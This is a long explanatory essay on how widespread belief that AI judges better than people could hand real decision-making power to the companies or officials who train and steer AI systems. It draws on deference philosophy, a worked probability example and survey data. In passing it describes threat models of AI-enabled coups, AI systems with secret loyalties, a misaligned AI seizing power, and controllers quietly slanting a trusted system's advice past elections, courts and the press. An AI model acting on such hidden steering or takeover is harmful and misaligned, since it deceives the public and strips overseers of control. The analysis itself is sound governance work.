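# How belief in AI superiority could concentrate power in those who control AI

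## The argument and the terms it uses

Many people now ask AI systems for judgements as well as information, and some believe that the systems judge better than people do. According to one argument in AI governance, this belief could shift political power even if the systems judge badly. If enough citizens and officials hold it, they may accept the systems' answers on public questions, and the people who train, instruct or restrict the systems will then make the decisions in practice.

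A hypothetical town council buys an AI system to help draft its yearly budget. In the first year, the councillors compare the system's draft with the treasurer's and argue about both. By the fifth year, they routinely adopt the system's draft without debate or changes. The law has not changed and the council still votes, so when a resident complains about the closed library, a clerk correctly replies that the council decided to close it. But someone trying to predict next year's budget would learn very little from talking to the councillors.

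The councillors are deferring. Deference means accepting an answer because of who or what gave it, rather than because one has weighed the reasons for it. This is ordinary behaviour. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) gives the example of a patient who asks a doctor for a diagnosis because they recognise the doctor's expertise. The council defers because of perceived superiority, the belief that an AI system judges better than oneself or than human experts, whether or not it does. The controller is the person, company or state that can decide how to train, instruct or change the system and who may use it. In the town this is probably the supplier, though it could also be a town manager who writes the system's standing instructions.

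Power concentration means that a few people make decisions that bind many, without effective checks. A town council is already a few people deciding for many, so the checks matter more here than the number of people deciding. Voters can remove a councillor but not the supplier of the software that drafts the town's budget. The number of people deciding becomes important when the same supplier drafts the budgets of five hundred towns. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes this as an asymmetry of epistemic power, in which a small number of AI systems mediate what large populations believe.

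Writers on the subject often use "power concentration" to mean something much bigger. Longview Philanthropy's 2026 *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* concerns a small group gaining durable control over everyone else's lives. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, counts only cases in which a majority of people are severely disempowered and the new order entrenches itself beyond challenge. It follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the ability to get the outcomes one favours even when others resist. The council fits that definition only awkwardly, because nobody there is resisting, and a supplier whose customers defer to it gets its way before any opposition forms.

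The argument has five premises:

1. Many people come to believe that AI judges better than humans do, beyond what the evidence shows.
2. The belief makes them defer to AI systems' answers.
3. On public matters, deference hardens into authority: officials and citizens treat the answer as settling the question.
4. A controller can steer the answers, shaping them deliberately to serve its own interests, without losing the deference.
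5. The usual checks, such as elections, courts, the press and rival experts, do not catch the steering.

If all five hold, the power to decide moves to the controller, whatever the law says about who decides.

Published papers already make versions of the argument's separate steps. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a widespread belief in medicine that AI systems already outperform clinicians, with the human in the loop reduced to something like a signatory, and says the evidence does not justify the shift. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) predicts that people will defer excessively to AI agents they perceive as having superhuman intellect. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) makes the step from deference to authority, arguing that people who adopt AI for consequential decisions such as hiring and credit scoring implicitly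 transfer legitimacy to it. These are mostly claims about tendencies, and none establishes how strong the tendency is.

The argument needs all five premises to be true, which is less likely than any one of them being true. If a reader gives each premise a four-in-five chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The premises can also hold in one institution and fail in another, so it is often more useful to ask where they hold than whether they hold everywhere.

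### Belief without capability

Most warnings about AI and power start from what AI systems can do. Two thought experiments separate what the systems can do from what people believe they can do.

A machine can give its supplier power even if it has no ability, as long as people trust it. A town's budget system might be a sealed box that shuffles last year's figures at random, while the councillors think it the wisest adviser they have ever had and adopt its drafts. If nobody interfered with the box, the council would lose the decision but nobody would gain it, because chance would set the budget. If the supplier could open the box and wrote in the figures, the supplier would set the budget. Deference is therefore enough to take power from the council, but someone else gains that power only by steering what the machine produces.

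People would stop trusting such a box if the roads flooded or paychecks bounced. This limits the argument for any part of a budget where mistakes show up quickly. People would be much less likely to lose trust over questions where the results arrive years later or where they dispute what a good result would be, such as whether the town should have kept the library or built the bypass.

If a machine forecasts the town's revenue far better than the treasurer can, but nobody trusts it and the councillors file its reports unread, its controller has no influence over the budget. The controller could still profit from the machine, for instance by trading the town's bonds on its forecasts, but that power would come from the machine's capability and not from the council's beliefs.

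Together these cases give four combinations of real and believed superiority.

| | People believe the system judges better | People do not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| The system does judge better | People defer, often with good results; a controller can steer | People ignore good advice; a controller gains only by using the system itself |
| The system does not judge better | People defer to poor or middling advice; a controller can steer | People treat the system as an ordinary tool |

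The argument depends on belief, so it applies only to the left-hand column, but it works in both rows. Where the system really is better and people have good evidence of it, the opening premise is false because their belief does not go beyond the evidence, yet power can still move to the controller. The words "beyond what the evidence shows" are therefore stronger than the conclusion requires. The premise includes them because overestimated systems are the clearest case, as deferring to them brings no benefit to offset the loss of control.

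The two rows also need different remedies. To weaken the council's trust in a mediocre system, someone can show the councillors its mistakes. With an excellent system, there may be few mistakes to show until the steering begins, and by then the councillors have a long record of being right to agree with it. Power can transfer without a capable system, but capability often causes the belief in the system's superiority and probably makes that belief harder to shake.

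Believing that an AI is superior is not quite enough to make people defer to it either. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025) records Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, telling an audience of bankers that ChatGPT was a better diagnostician than most doctors in the world. Altman then said he would not want to entrust his medical fate to it without a human doctor involved, and asked whether anybody in the room would, "even though you know it's better". He perceived the AI as superior but was unwilling to defer to it, although he had strong commercial reasons to recommend deference.

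### Other routes to concentrated power

Persuasion by argument is the route that looks most like deference from outside. If a councillor reads the system's case for closing the library, checks the visitor numbers and changes her mind, she has not deferred. A rough test is whether she would accept the same case from an anonymous letter. If she would, the reasons persuaded her, and an opponent can change her mind again with better ones. Otherwise she was relying on the source, and better reasons from an opponent with a lesser reputation would have little effect. Real cases mix persuasion and deference, because a long and fluent explanation can lead people to trust its source even when nobody checks it.

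A coup carried out with capable AI requires no such trust. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. It identifies three risk factors: an AI workforce loyal to a single leader, secret loyalties built into AI systems, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Rulers have always needed soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate, but AI could replace them. In the belief pathway, people stay in their posts and cooperate. This makes it gentler and easier to reverse, since the councillors could stop deferring at their next meeting if someone there still knows how to draw up a budget.

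Economic displacement reduces people's leverage. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2026 survey of the field on the forum LessWrong, names the automation of labour as the main driver, because the powerful no longer need to listen to people whose work they can do without. As income moves from workers to the owners of capital, so does political influence. The council story differs in that it doesn't require anyone to lose a job.

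The LessWrong survey quotes Davidson's observation that an AI seizing power for itself has nearly the same structure as an AI-enabled coup. In both, humanity builds superhuman AI, which then seizes power, either for itself if it is misaligned or for a small group that controls it. The belief pathway involves neither superhuman ability nor a seizure of power, and the AI system at its centre does not need to have goals of its own.

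A more similar argument is AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, written up in 2024 by Katja Grace and colleagues. In it, AI systems actually become much better at making decisions, people hand over most decisions for that reason, and humans lose control of the future. Competition can drive this handover even when people have little belief in AI superiority. Altman told the bankers about a client who feared that a bank that did not adopt AI would cease to exist. Town councils don't face comparable pressure, because no rival council can take over the town, so the handover depends more on belief in government than in business.

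Grace and her co-authors also give the main counterargument, that owning software far superior to oneself does not generally seem to disempower anybody, even when the software makes many "decisions" along the way. This is a good reply when software carries out its user's wishes, as when a navigation app picks the turns to a destination the driver chose. It is less good for the council, which has also let the system choose the goals and does not control that system.

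### Where the argument comes from

The idea of a governing machine is about as old as cybernetics. Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010) recounts how a Dominican friar, Father Dubarle, wrote about Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, under the headline "towards the governing machine" (in translation). The emphasis on belief is more recent. ArtsJournal's *In the Church of Big Data* (2016) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari on a new narrative, spread by Silicon Valley, that "legitimises the authority of algorithms" much as religious myths once legitimised divine authority. Elsewhere Harari describes an algorithm that warns a prime minister of a financial crisis and prescribes a response, but cannot explain it to a human. In this scenario the algorithm is in control, although the prime minister remains in office.

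Altman described almost the same scenario at the Federal Reserve's conference on 22 July 2025. Asked what kept him up at night, he named three fears. The first was an adversary getting superintelligence first, and the second was a loss of control over AI. The third, which he found harder to imagine, was that models could "accidentally take over the world" because society comes to rely on systems it cannot understand. He mentioned young people who tell ChatGPT everything and do whatever it says. For the longer term, he asked what would happen if AI became so capable that an American president "cannot do better than following ChatGPT-7's recommendation" but could not really understand the advice either. Altman said that following it might be right in each case, but that society would still have handed over a significant part of its decision-making.

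Altman's president belongs in the top left of the table, where the system is better and people know it. No one in his scenario controls the system. He stressed that it could unfold without malevolence from anyone, and did not mention that his own company would be training ChatGPT-7. But he had praised language models earlier in the same conversation for being "so steerable", in answer to a question about bias in lending, saying that a model told to disregard some factor will generally comply. Together, the two answers contain most of the argument that when people defer to an AI they believe is superior, they could give power to whoever steers it.

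The controller does appear in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile Hadshar wrote for the careers-advice organisation in 2025. It shares its title with the LessWrong survey. Hadshar describes three routes by which a few people could come to make all the important decisions: power grabs, economic forces, and "epistemic interference", meaning the erosion of most people's ability to understand events and coordinate in their own interests. Under epistemic interference she lists secrecy, the speed of change, campaigns of persuasion, and biased AI advisers. She writes that people may come to depend on AI to make sense of the world, while its advice subtly favours the companies that built it, by design or because nobody thought carefully about the training. In her invented scenario, a president proposes to block a merger between two AI companies. Economic models produced by systems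 that run on one company's architecture predict collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped.

Hadshar thinks epistemic interference alone probably would not produce extreme concentration of power, though it could contribute. In *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post introducing the piece, she reports finding "surprisingly little analysis" of how it would happen concretely. She added in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast that if AI stopped improving, she would worry about moderate concentration, not the extreme kind. That is a fair estimate of how much power belief could concentrate without new capability. A trusted but mediocre AI adviser might give a supplier control of many towns' budgets, but it is hard to see how it could give anyone control of the world.

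Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, raised the most serious objection to the argument, which is that the public does not much trust AI, and people who ask ChatGPT about OpenAI already expect a slanted answer. Hadshar replied that people could also have dismissed everything on the internet, but instead developed habits about what to believe there. She also thought the general public might be the wrong group to watch. Journalists and the Supreme Court are narrower checks on power, and she expects the volume and pace of information to force them to use AI as a filter. They would then be using AI because they need it, not because they believe it is superior. A judge with too much to read may rely on an AI summary without thinking the system wiser than a judge, and a controller who slanted the summary would still gain influence.

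## When it is reasonable to defer to a better judge

Philosophers call a source that people defer to, such as a pharmacist advising on a dose, an epistemic authority. They disagree about whether the source must actually be more reliable than the people who defer to it. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, sets out the main definitions. On a subjective definition, a source is an authority for anyone who believes it is substantially better placed to find the truth. On an objective definition, the source must actually have that advantage, whatever people believe. Jäger prefers to require both. The advantage must be substantial, so someone who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

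A mediocre budget system that councillors revere is an authority only in the subjective sense. Whether it is reasonable for them to follow it depends on how good it is and on what they do with their own reasons after hearing its answer.

### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gave the strictest account of this kind of deference in a 2012 book. Under her pre-emption thesis, the fact that an authority believes something "replaces my other reasons" for or against believing it. A patient who hears her doctor's diagnosis need not forget her own hunch, but she should stop counting it as a reason for or against the diagnosis. Zagzebski adapted the idea from Joseph Raz, who had applied it to political authority.

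The main support for pre-emption is the track-record argument. Suppose someone gives an authority's view extra weight but still sometimes overrules it. When she follows the authority, she errs at the authority's rate, and when she overrules it, she errs at her own higher rate. She can therefore match the authority only by following it every time.

Defenders of the total evidence view hold that an authority's word is one more piece of evidence, perhaps a very strong one, which people should weigh with everything else they know. They point out that authorities don't know everything. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed him, though he may have had good reasons for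 his own plan that the instructor never considered. Outrageous advice is also a problem for pre-emption. Zagzebski agrees that a patient should drop a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills a day, but the patient has to use some judgement of her own to notice that anything is wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each judge whether a patient has a certain infection, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The doctor is right 70% of the time and the AI 90% of the time, whichever answer is true, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, both will be right in about 63, only the AI in 27, only the doctor in 7, and neither in 3. They disagree in 34 cases, and the AI is right in 27 of those, or about 79%.

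The track-record argument works here. A doctor who always follows the AI will be right in 90 cases. If she sides with herself in a random half of the disagreements, she will be right in only 80.

But the total evidence view gives better levels of confidence. The doctor should be 79% sure of the AI's answer when it contradicts her and about 95% sure (63/66) when it agrees with her. Pre-emption would leave her at 90% in both cases. The difference matters if a treatment is worth its risks at 85% confidence but not at 79%.

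Which view is right matters less for power, because on either view the doctor ends up with the AI's answer in all 100 cases, even if she carefully weighs her own evidence in each. Her own judgement changes the outcome only when it is unusually strong. Suppose she can recognise a type of case in which she is right 95% of the time and the AI is still right 90% of the time. When the AI contradicts her in such a case, it has only a 32% chance of being right. Agreement among colleagues can also change the outcome. If two doctors who are each right 70% of the time independently disagree with the AI, it still has a 62% chance of being right, but with three such doctors its chance falls to 41%.

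All of these figures assume independent errors, but in practice a doctor and an AI may both be wrong on the same difficult cases. The table keeps their accuracy at 70% and 90% and changes only how often they are wrong together.

| Cases in 100 where both are wrong | AI is right when they disagree | Shared answer is right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 100% |
| 3 (independent errors) | 79% | 95% |
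| 6 | 86% | 92% |
| 10 | 100% | 87.5% |

As the errors overlap more, the doctor has less reason to keep her own view when she and the AI disagree, and less reason to be reassured when they agree. In the bottom row she makes every mistake the AI makes, plus others of her own, so she is useless as a check on it. Doctors who learned medicine from the AI's answers would probably be further down the table. The 41% figure also would not apply to three colleagues who had all consulted the same AI, because their opinions would not be independent.

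### Lange's conditions for deferring to AI

Benjamin Lange applied this debate to machines in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. He calls a system an "artificial epistemic authority" if it has proved reliable and is better placed than its users to judge. Lange rejects pre-emption for such systems, arguing that the standard objections to it become more serious when the authority is an AI. Pre-emption is still especially tempting with these systems, because they don't get tired and may have far better records than any person.

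Users who know an AI system's track record may assume it has already considered everything they know, and so discard evidence it never had. Trust in a bad source can also be harder to shake when that source is an AI system. Followers of a misguided human expert may notice hesitation or contradictions, but an AI system gives few such signs and may also shape what else its users read. The lack of warning signs applies more to an image classifier than to a chatbot, which will give reasons on request, though those reasons may not be what produced the answer. Finally, a doctor who abandons her own reasoning for an unexplained verdict has no other reasoning to replace it.

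Lange therefore favours a version of the total evidence view. Users should withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has a validated record.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

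Otherwise, the user defers, which brings the account closer to pre-emption than its name suggests. The exceptions protect only a user alert and skilled enough to notice them, which the councillors no longer are by the fifth year. Lange expects conditional deference to keep experts in practice because they have to keep looking for exceptions. This is plausible, but his argument is philosophical, and he offers no data on whether busy professionals would keep looking.

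He concludes that few current systems qualify as artificial epistemic authorities. To qualify, a system needs sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability and some way for users to detect problems. Narrow medical-imaging systems come close if they have gone through rigorous clinical validation. Greater capability alone would not qualify a general model, since two of the three requirements concern checking. The town's budget system would not qualify either, because nobody has validated it for choosing between a library and a bypass.

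### Whether an accurate system is an expert

Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Experts or Authorities?*. They draw on virtue epistemology, which assesses knowers by their intellectual abilities and not just by how often they are right. In their view, expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack, so a system's high accuracy does not oblige people to rely on it. They think a person who has successfully made the system part of their own thinking can form a "hybrid" agent with it that can be an expert. According to *New Publication*, a summary from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, they allow AI itself only a weak authority in certain contexts.

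Zagzebski requires much less of an authority. She counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, according to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, although a thermometer does not understand heat. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) make a similar reply to another critic of the comparison between AI and experts. They say the comparison was meant only to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, and add that AI may be a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

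This is partly a dispute about the word "expert", but understanding has a practical use. A doctor who knows why a test works can often tell when a patient's condition would make it misleading. A system without that understanding may give its usual confident answer. This is a good reason to defer to a system only in conditions where somebody has tested it.

The objection is weaker against the argument about power, because people can defer to a system that is not an expert. The hybrid agent also needs a human who contributes something, and councillors who adopt a draft without reading it contribute only their votes.

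### Deference as a rule about probabilities

Formal epistemologists, who model beliefs as probabilities, have a precise definition of deference. Treating a source as an expert on some claim *q* means adopting its probability for *q* once one learns what it is:

C(*q* | P(*q*) = *x*) = *x*

Here C is the hearer's probability and P is the source's. If a trusted forecaster puts the chance of rain at 70%, the hearer should too. Philosophers call such principles Reflection principles.

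The doctor's case has already shown one way deference can go wrong. If she learns that the AI is 90% sure of an answer she had independently rejected, she should be only 79% sure of it, because she has evidence that the AI lacks. She could instead tell the AI what she has found and adopt its revised probability, as Lange also suggests. This uses her evidence but lets the AI decide how much weight to give it.

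Reflection can fail even when the hearer has no evidence of her own. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) considers "modest" experts, who are not certain that their own opinions are the ones to trust. In one example, either *a* or *b* is true, and the hearer thinks them equally likely. If *a* is true, the expert gives *a* a probability of 90%. If *b* is true, the expert gives *b* a probability of 80%. A hearer who knows this and learns that the expert gives *a* 90% should be certain of *a*, because the expert holds that opinion only when *a* is true. Reflection requires her to be only 90% confident.

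Under New Reflection, a common repair, the hearer adopts the probability the expert would have after learning that its opinions are the expert ones. Dorst and colleagues show that "anti-experts" can also satisfy this principle. Suppose exactly one of *a* and *b* is true, and the source always gives the true one a probability of only 20%. A hearer who knew this could infer the truth from the source's opinion, and so could the source once it learned that this opinion was the expert one, so New Reflection holds. But anyone who let the source place their bets would lose every time, because it always favors the false option.

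They propose a test based on decisions. You defer to an expert if, whatever decision you face, you would rather make it with the expert's probabilities than with your own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney, and prove it equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust:

E(*X* | E*ₚ*(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*

Here *X* is any uncertain quantity, E is the hearer's estimate and E*ₚ* is the expert's. If the hearer learns that the expert's estimate is at least *t*, the hearer's estimate should also be at least *t*, but the two need not match. This allows for experts with known flaws. The forum post *local trust* describes an adviser, Alice, who is overconfident when she is 75% sure of something. Copying her 75% would be a mistake, but you would still do better on average by letting her choose for you.

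The theorem assumes that the expert supplies the probabilities, but that the payoffs are those of the person who defers. Someone with a real power of attorney might serve their own interests instead, for example by selling your house cheaply to a cousin. The theorem gives no reason to trust an adviser that chooses by its own payoffs, or one whose owner has altered the probabilities it reports.

### Reliability and loyalty

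A strong objection is that if AI really is the better judge, people who defer to it are correct and there is nothing to worry about. In the worked example, a doctor who insisted on deciding for herself would misjudge 20 more patients in every hundred than one who followed the AI. If she refused good advice to guard against being steered, her patients would suffer for it.

But a better judge may not be a faithful adviser. In Jäger's fullest definition, an epistemic authority must be "able, and prepared" to help the hearer reach the hearer's own epistemic goals. A track record is mostly evidence of ability. The AI's 90% has to come from questions whose answers somebody could check, and on most of those, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, its controller would gain nothing from a wrong answer. The controller could steer the AI only on the few questions where the controller has a stake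 and nobody can check the answer, without changing the AI's record.

Suppose the town's system has forecast the cost of clearing snow very accurately for four winters, and the council then asks it whether to put the software contract out to tender. The forecasts are good evidence that the system can estimate costs, but the council can learn almost nothing from them about whether the supplier has influenced the system's answer on the contract.

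Human advisers present the same problem. An accountant may be excellent on tax and still earn a commission on the funds she recommends. Lange lists freedom from social and economic pressures as an attraction of AI systems, since it could reduce conflicts of interest. The software is free of those pressures, but its controller is not, and may have shareholders to please or an election to win. Lange's conditions could catch steering if evidence of bias came out or a comparably reliable source disagreed. But a careful controller would try to hide the evidence, and reliable sources often disagree on contested questions, so one more disagreement would not look suspicious.

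A good record is some evidence of loyalty. Clumsy attempts to steer the answers would spoil that record, and a supplier that depends on its reputation has a reason to stay honest. This reassurance is strongest where someone later checks the answers, as when a biopsy confirms or refutes a diagnosis, and much weaker on questions like the bypass. Where a choice depends on what the town ought to value, philosophers also dispute whether anyone should defer at all.

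*Facing AI*, a 2023 conference abstract, argues that the reliability of epistemic authorities can justify deferring to them, but that deferring to AI may harm democratic deliberation and lead to misuse of political power. The two claims are compatible because the justification applies to each decision separately. Each of the five hundred councils that share a supplier may be right to adopt a better budget than it could have written, but the supplier can still alter all five hundred budgets.

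## Why people judge AI superior, and how many do

A doctor who has studied an AI system's validated record has good reason to think it judges well. Most people have never seen such a record, and many of the systems they use don't have one. They have to judge them by other signs, some of which would make a mediocre system look superior.

### Machines as exact and impartial

Psychologists use the term "machine heuristic" for the tendency to assume that machines are precise, objective and free of human error. This assumption works well for a calculator, which applies the same rules to every sum, but less well for a language model, which generates text from learned patterns and may give different answers to the same question. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that people credit chatbots with both the objectivity they expect of machines and the understanding they expect of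 human experts.

AI's supposed impartiality is particularly attractive in politics. A resident who thinks the councillors favour their friends may prefer a budget drafted by AI, which has no friends, although the company that supplies it might have people it wants to favour.

Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, tested whether people's general beliefs about machines are associated with deference to algorithms. "Algority" is their word for a person's tendency to give algorithms authority that human experts might otherwise have. Between November 2022 and January 2024, they surveyed 610 people in Italy, first recruiting computer science students in Milan and then reaching others through participants' contacts. More than 60% of the sample was under 26.

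One part of the questionnaire measured faith in automation with statements such as "Automated systems have 100% perfect performance". Another part asked participants, for example, to imagine that they had been falsely accused of a crime and to choose between a judge, a jury, an AI that calculates the probability of guilt, and panels that combine people with such an AI. They also chose between a navigation system and a friend's directions to her own house.

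People with more faith in perfect automation were only slightly more likely to expect AI to make fewer errors than renowned experts. The correlation was 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For general trust in automation, the correlation was slightly stronger, at 0.22. General trust correlated most strongly with willingness to see AI replace people, at 0.26, which accounts for only about 7% of the variation between participants. Milella and Cabitza call the practical implications minimal.

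If the machine heuristic were the main reason people think AI superior, these correlations should be larger. But the survey asked about "automated systems" in general, and someone can doubt those and still be impressed by a particular chatbot. The kind of task also matters. Milella and Cabitza cite earlier experiments in which people relied more on algorithms than on humans for numerical questions with a correct answer, but more on humans for predicting which jokes people would find funny. A town budget looks like a numerical question, but much of it depends on what the town values.

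### Confident language and displayed reasoning

In ordinary conversation, people assume that speakers believe what they say and have some evidence for it, so they take confidence as a sign of good evidence. According to research cited in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, people rely on a witness's confidence even when the testimony contains contradictions. The paper suggests that AI answers may be compelling for the same reason, though a model's confident wording may reflect only the kind of answer its training rewarded.

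The direct evidence for this is thin. The paper notes that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI-written search summaries click on the link to check it, but this is hard to interpret because someone looking up the height of a mountain may not care enough to check. The paper also cites a more telling experiment by Ding and colleagues (2025), which it says indicates that the mere presence of citations can make people trust an answer, even when the citations are random.

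Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The steps let the model do more computation first, which usually makes its answers more accurate. Users may see the steps, a summary, or just labels such as "planning" and "evaluating". The displayed steps look like careful human reasoning even when they did not produce the answer, and a reader may take them as a sign that the system understands the question.

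When an AI shows its reasoning, it is natural to treat it as a mind, but users must also believe that this mind is better than their own before they will defer to it. As the paper points out, people can think too, but most of them wouldn't be asked to calculate a drug dose. In a clinical study the paper cites, some participants saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". They could only have reached that conclusion if they already thought highly of the model.

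The paper makes an argument without reporting a new experiment, and it describes the evidence from general use as largely anecdotal. Displayed reasoning could also lower people's opinion of an AI rather than raise it. A councillor who found the library open last Saturday will think less of the system's advice if she reads in its reasoning that the library is closed on Saturdays. To catch the error, she has to read the steps, not just notice that there are many.

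### From one task to the next

People who see an AI system do one thing well may conclude that it does other things well too. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* calls this a fallacy of composition and gives the example of a model that detects pneumonia on chest scans. A hospital might assume the model is good at diagnosis in general, when it may do badly on rarer diseases or on scans from a different population.

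This inference is often sound for people. Somebody who can prove a difficult theorem can almost certainly check a restaurant bill, because human abilities tend to be correlated. AI systems have less familiar combinations of abilities.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*, measured how far beliefs spread between tasks. They recruited 240 American adults, who each answered 30 questions with help from what appeared to be a single AI assistant, for 7,200 trials in total. There were ten questions in each of three tasks. The researchers had scripted the assistant's answers, so they could fix its accuracy:

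| Task | Assistant's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Finding grammatical errors | 30% |
| Planning a day's travel | 60% |
| Answering questions about pictures | 90% |

Participants received the tasks in different orders. For each question, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

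Participants' estimates of the assistant's accuracy carried over from one task to the next. When a participant's estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their starting estimate in the next was about 3 points higher, or 4.3 points in a simpler analysis. By the lower figure, a participant who finished the picture questions believing the assistant was 90% accurate would start the grammar task with an estimate 12 points higher than one who had finished at 50%.

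Some carryover between unrelated tasks seems reasonable, though Biswas and his co-authors treat all of it as irrational. If an unfamiliar assistant has just answered nine out of ten picture questions correctly, that is at least weak evidence that somebody built it competently. Some of the apparent carryover could also come from personality, since participants who generally trusted automation began every task with higher expectations. But personality can't explain all of it, because the researchers randomized the order of the tasks and the assistant's actual accuracy in one task also predicted participants' starting belief in the next, in an analysis that left out their stated beliefs.

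Participants then corrected their beliefs too slowly. The researchers compared them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If someone starts with belief *b* and holds it as firmly as if she had already seen *n* answers, then after *k* correct answers out of *t* her belief should be:

(*nb* + *k*) / (*n* + *t*)

Suppose a participant starts the grammar task believing that the assistant is right 70% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it get seven of ten earlier answers right. She then sees it get three of the next ten right. Her belief should fall to (7 + 3)/(10 + 10), or 50%. Participants' beliefs moved only about half as far as this formula required (0.52 of the way in the main analysis), which would leave her at about 60%, when the assistant's true accuracy was 30%.

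These beliefs affected what participants did. A belief 10 points higher raised the odds of letting the assistant answer by nearly a fifth. When the researchers considered this belief and self-confidence together, 10 more points of confidence in one's own ability lowered the odds by about 14%. People who scored higher on AI literacy expected slightly more of the assistant before seeing it do anything, so teaching people about AI will not necessarily make them more sceptical.

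The experiment gave participants unusually good conditions for learning, because they saw the right answer after every question. Councillors deciding on the bypass don't get that feedback. But low beliefs carried over from one task to another as well as high ones, so the council could lose confidence in the system's revenue forecasts because it had written the minutes badly.

### How many people think AI judges better

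The most quoted figures come from the Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public views on AI. *How the World Lives with AI*, its report on the 2025 surveys, says 37% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. Another of its publications, *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, gives the share as 38% across three of that year's rounds. In the ninth round, which had 1,103 participants from 69 countries, the share was 36.6%.

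This is the closest any of the surveys comes to measuring perceived superiority, but it compares AI with politicians, and in the fourth round only 28% of participants trusted elected officials to act in their best interests. Some of the 37% who agreed may therefore have a low opinion of their representatives rather than a high opinion of AI. Participants were also not asked whether AI judges better than they do themselves. Those who agreed did not necessarily want AI in charge, either. In the ninth round, only 3.7% chose an AI deciding on their behalf as the best way to handle community decisions, while 49.7% preferred to decide for themselves after an AI had helped them understand the issues.

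Sources report a 58% figure in two different ways. *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* and Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) report that 58% trust their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trust elected officials to do so.

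These claims differ because the first compares two levels of trust within each person, while the second reports answers to two separate questions. If 58% trust chatbots and 28% trust officials, the share who trust chatbots but not officials could range from 30%, if everyone who trusts officials also trusts chatbots, to 58%, if nobody trusts both.

The second version is probably correct. According to *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project asked people how far they trust AI chatbots to act in their best interests, and asked about faith and community leaders in the same way. The figure was 58% in the fourth round but 50% across three rounds together, and the yearly report gives 55% as the share who trust chatbots.

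A question about whether chatbots act in people's best interests measures perceived loyalty more than perceived ability. Respondents still trusted family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots, which is some evidence that people don't generally believe AI has overtaken human experts.

The samples are not representative of the world's population. Participants come from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online research. Sessions are online and last 15 to 60 minutes, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* page. Participants in the ninth round were disproportionately urban and digitally engaged, and 67% were under 35. The organisation describes that round as "not a nationally representative opinion poll", although its yearly report refers to "a representative sample of the globe".

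Hadfield (2026) measured the problem in *The Global Representativeness Index*, a paper from within the organisation. The surveys matched the world's population almost perfectly on gender and fairly well by continent. But when Hadfield divided people by country, gender and age together, about 66% of the sample's weight was in the wrong groups. Rural people were badly underrepresented. Some mismatch is unavoidable with 1,000 people and thousands of groups. The much larger World Values Survey scored worse on the same measure because it covered fewer countries in each round.

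Researchers can correct for such imbalances by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but this makes the results less precise. Hadfield calculates that a typical round of about 1,000 people is then only as precise as a random sample of 189. For a result of 37%, that means a margin of error of about 7 points either way instead of 3. People who take online surveys for money are also probably more comfortable with computers than their neighbours, and weighting can't correct for that.

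So the surveys support a limited version of the premise. Even if the true worldwide share were half what the surveys found, nearly one person in five would think AI could make better decisions than their representatives. But the surveys cover the general public, and the argument depends at least as much on what councillors, judges and civil servants believe.

### Distrust of AI and its makers

Other polls seem to point the opposite way. The Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, up from 37% in 2021 (reported in Staunstrup, 2026, *AI skulle vinna världen, istället växer misstron*). Worldwide, the share of people who said AI products made them nervous also rose to 52%, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), which draws on Ipsos surveys. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) lists AI among the most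 distrusted industries that the polling firm Morning Consult tracks.

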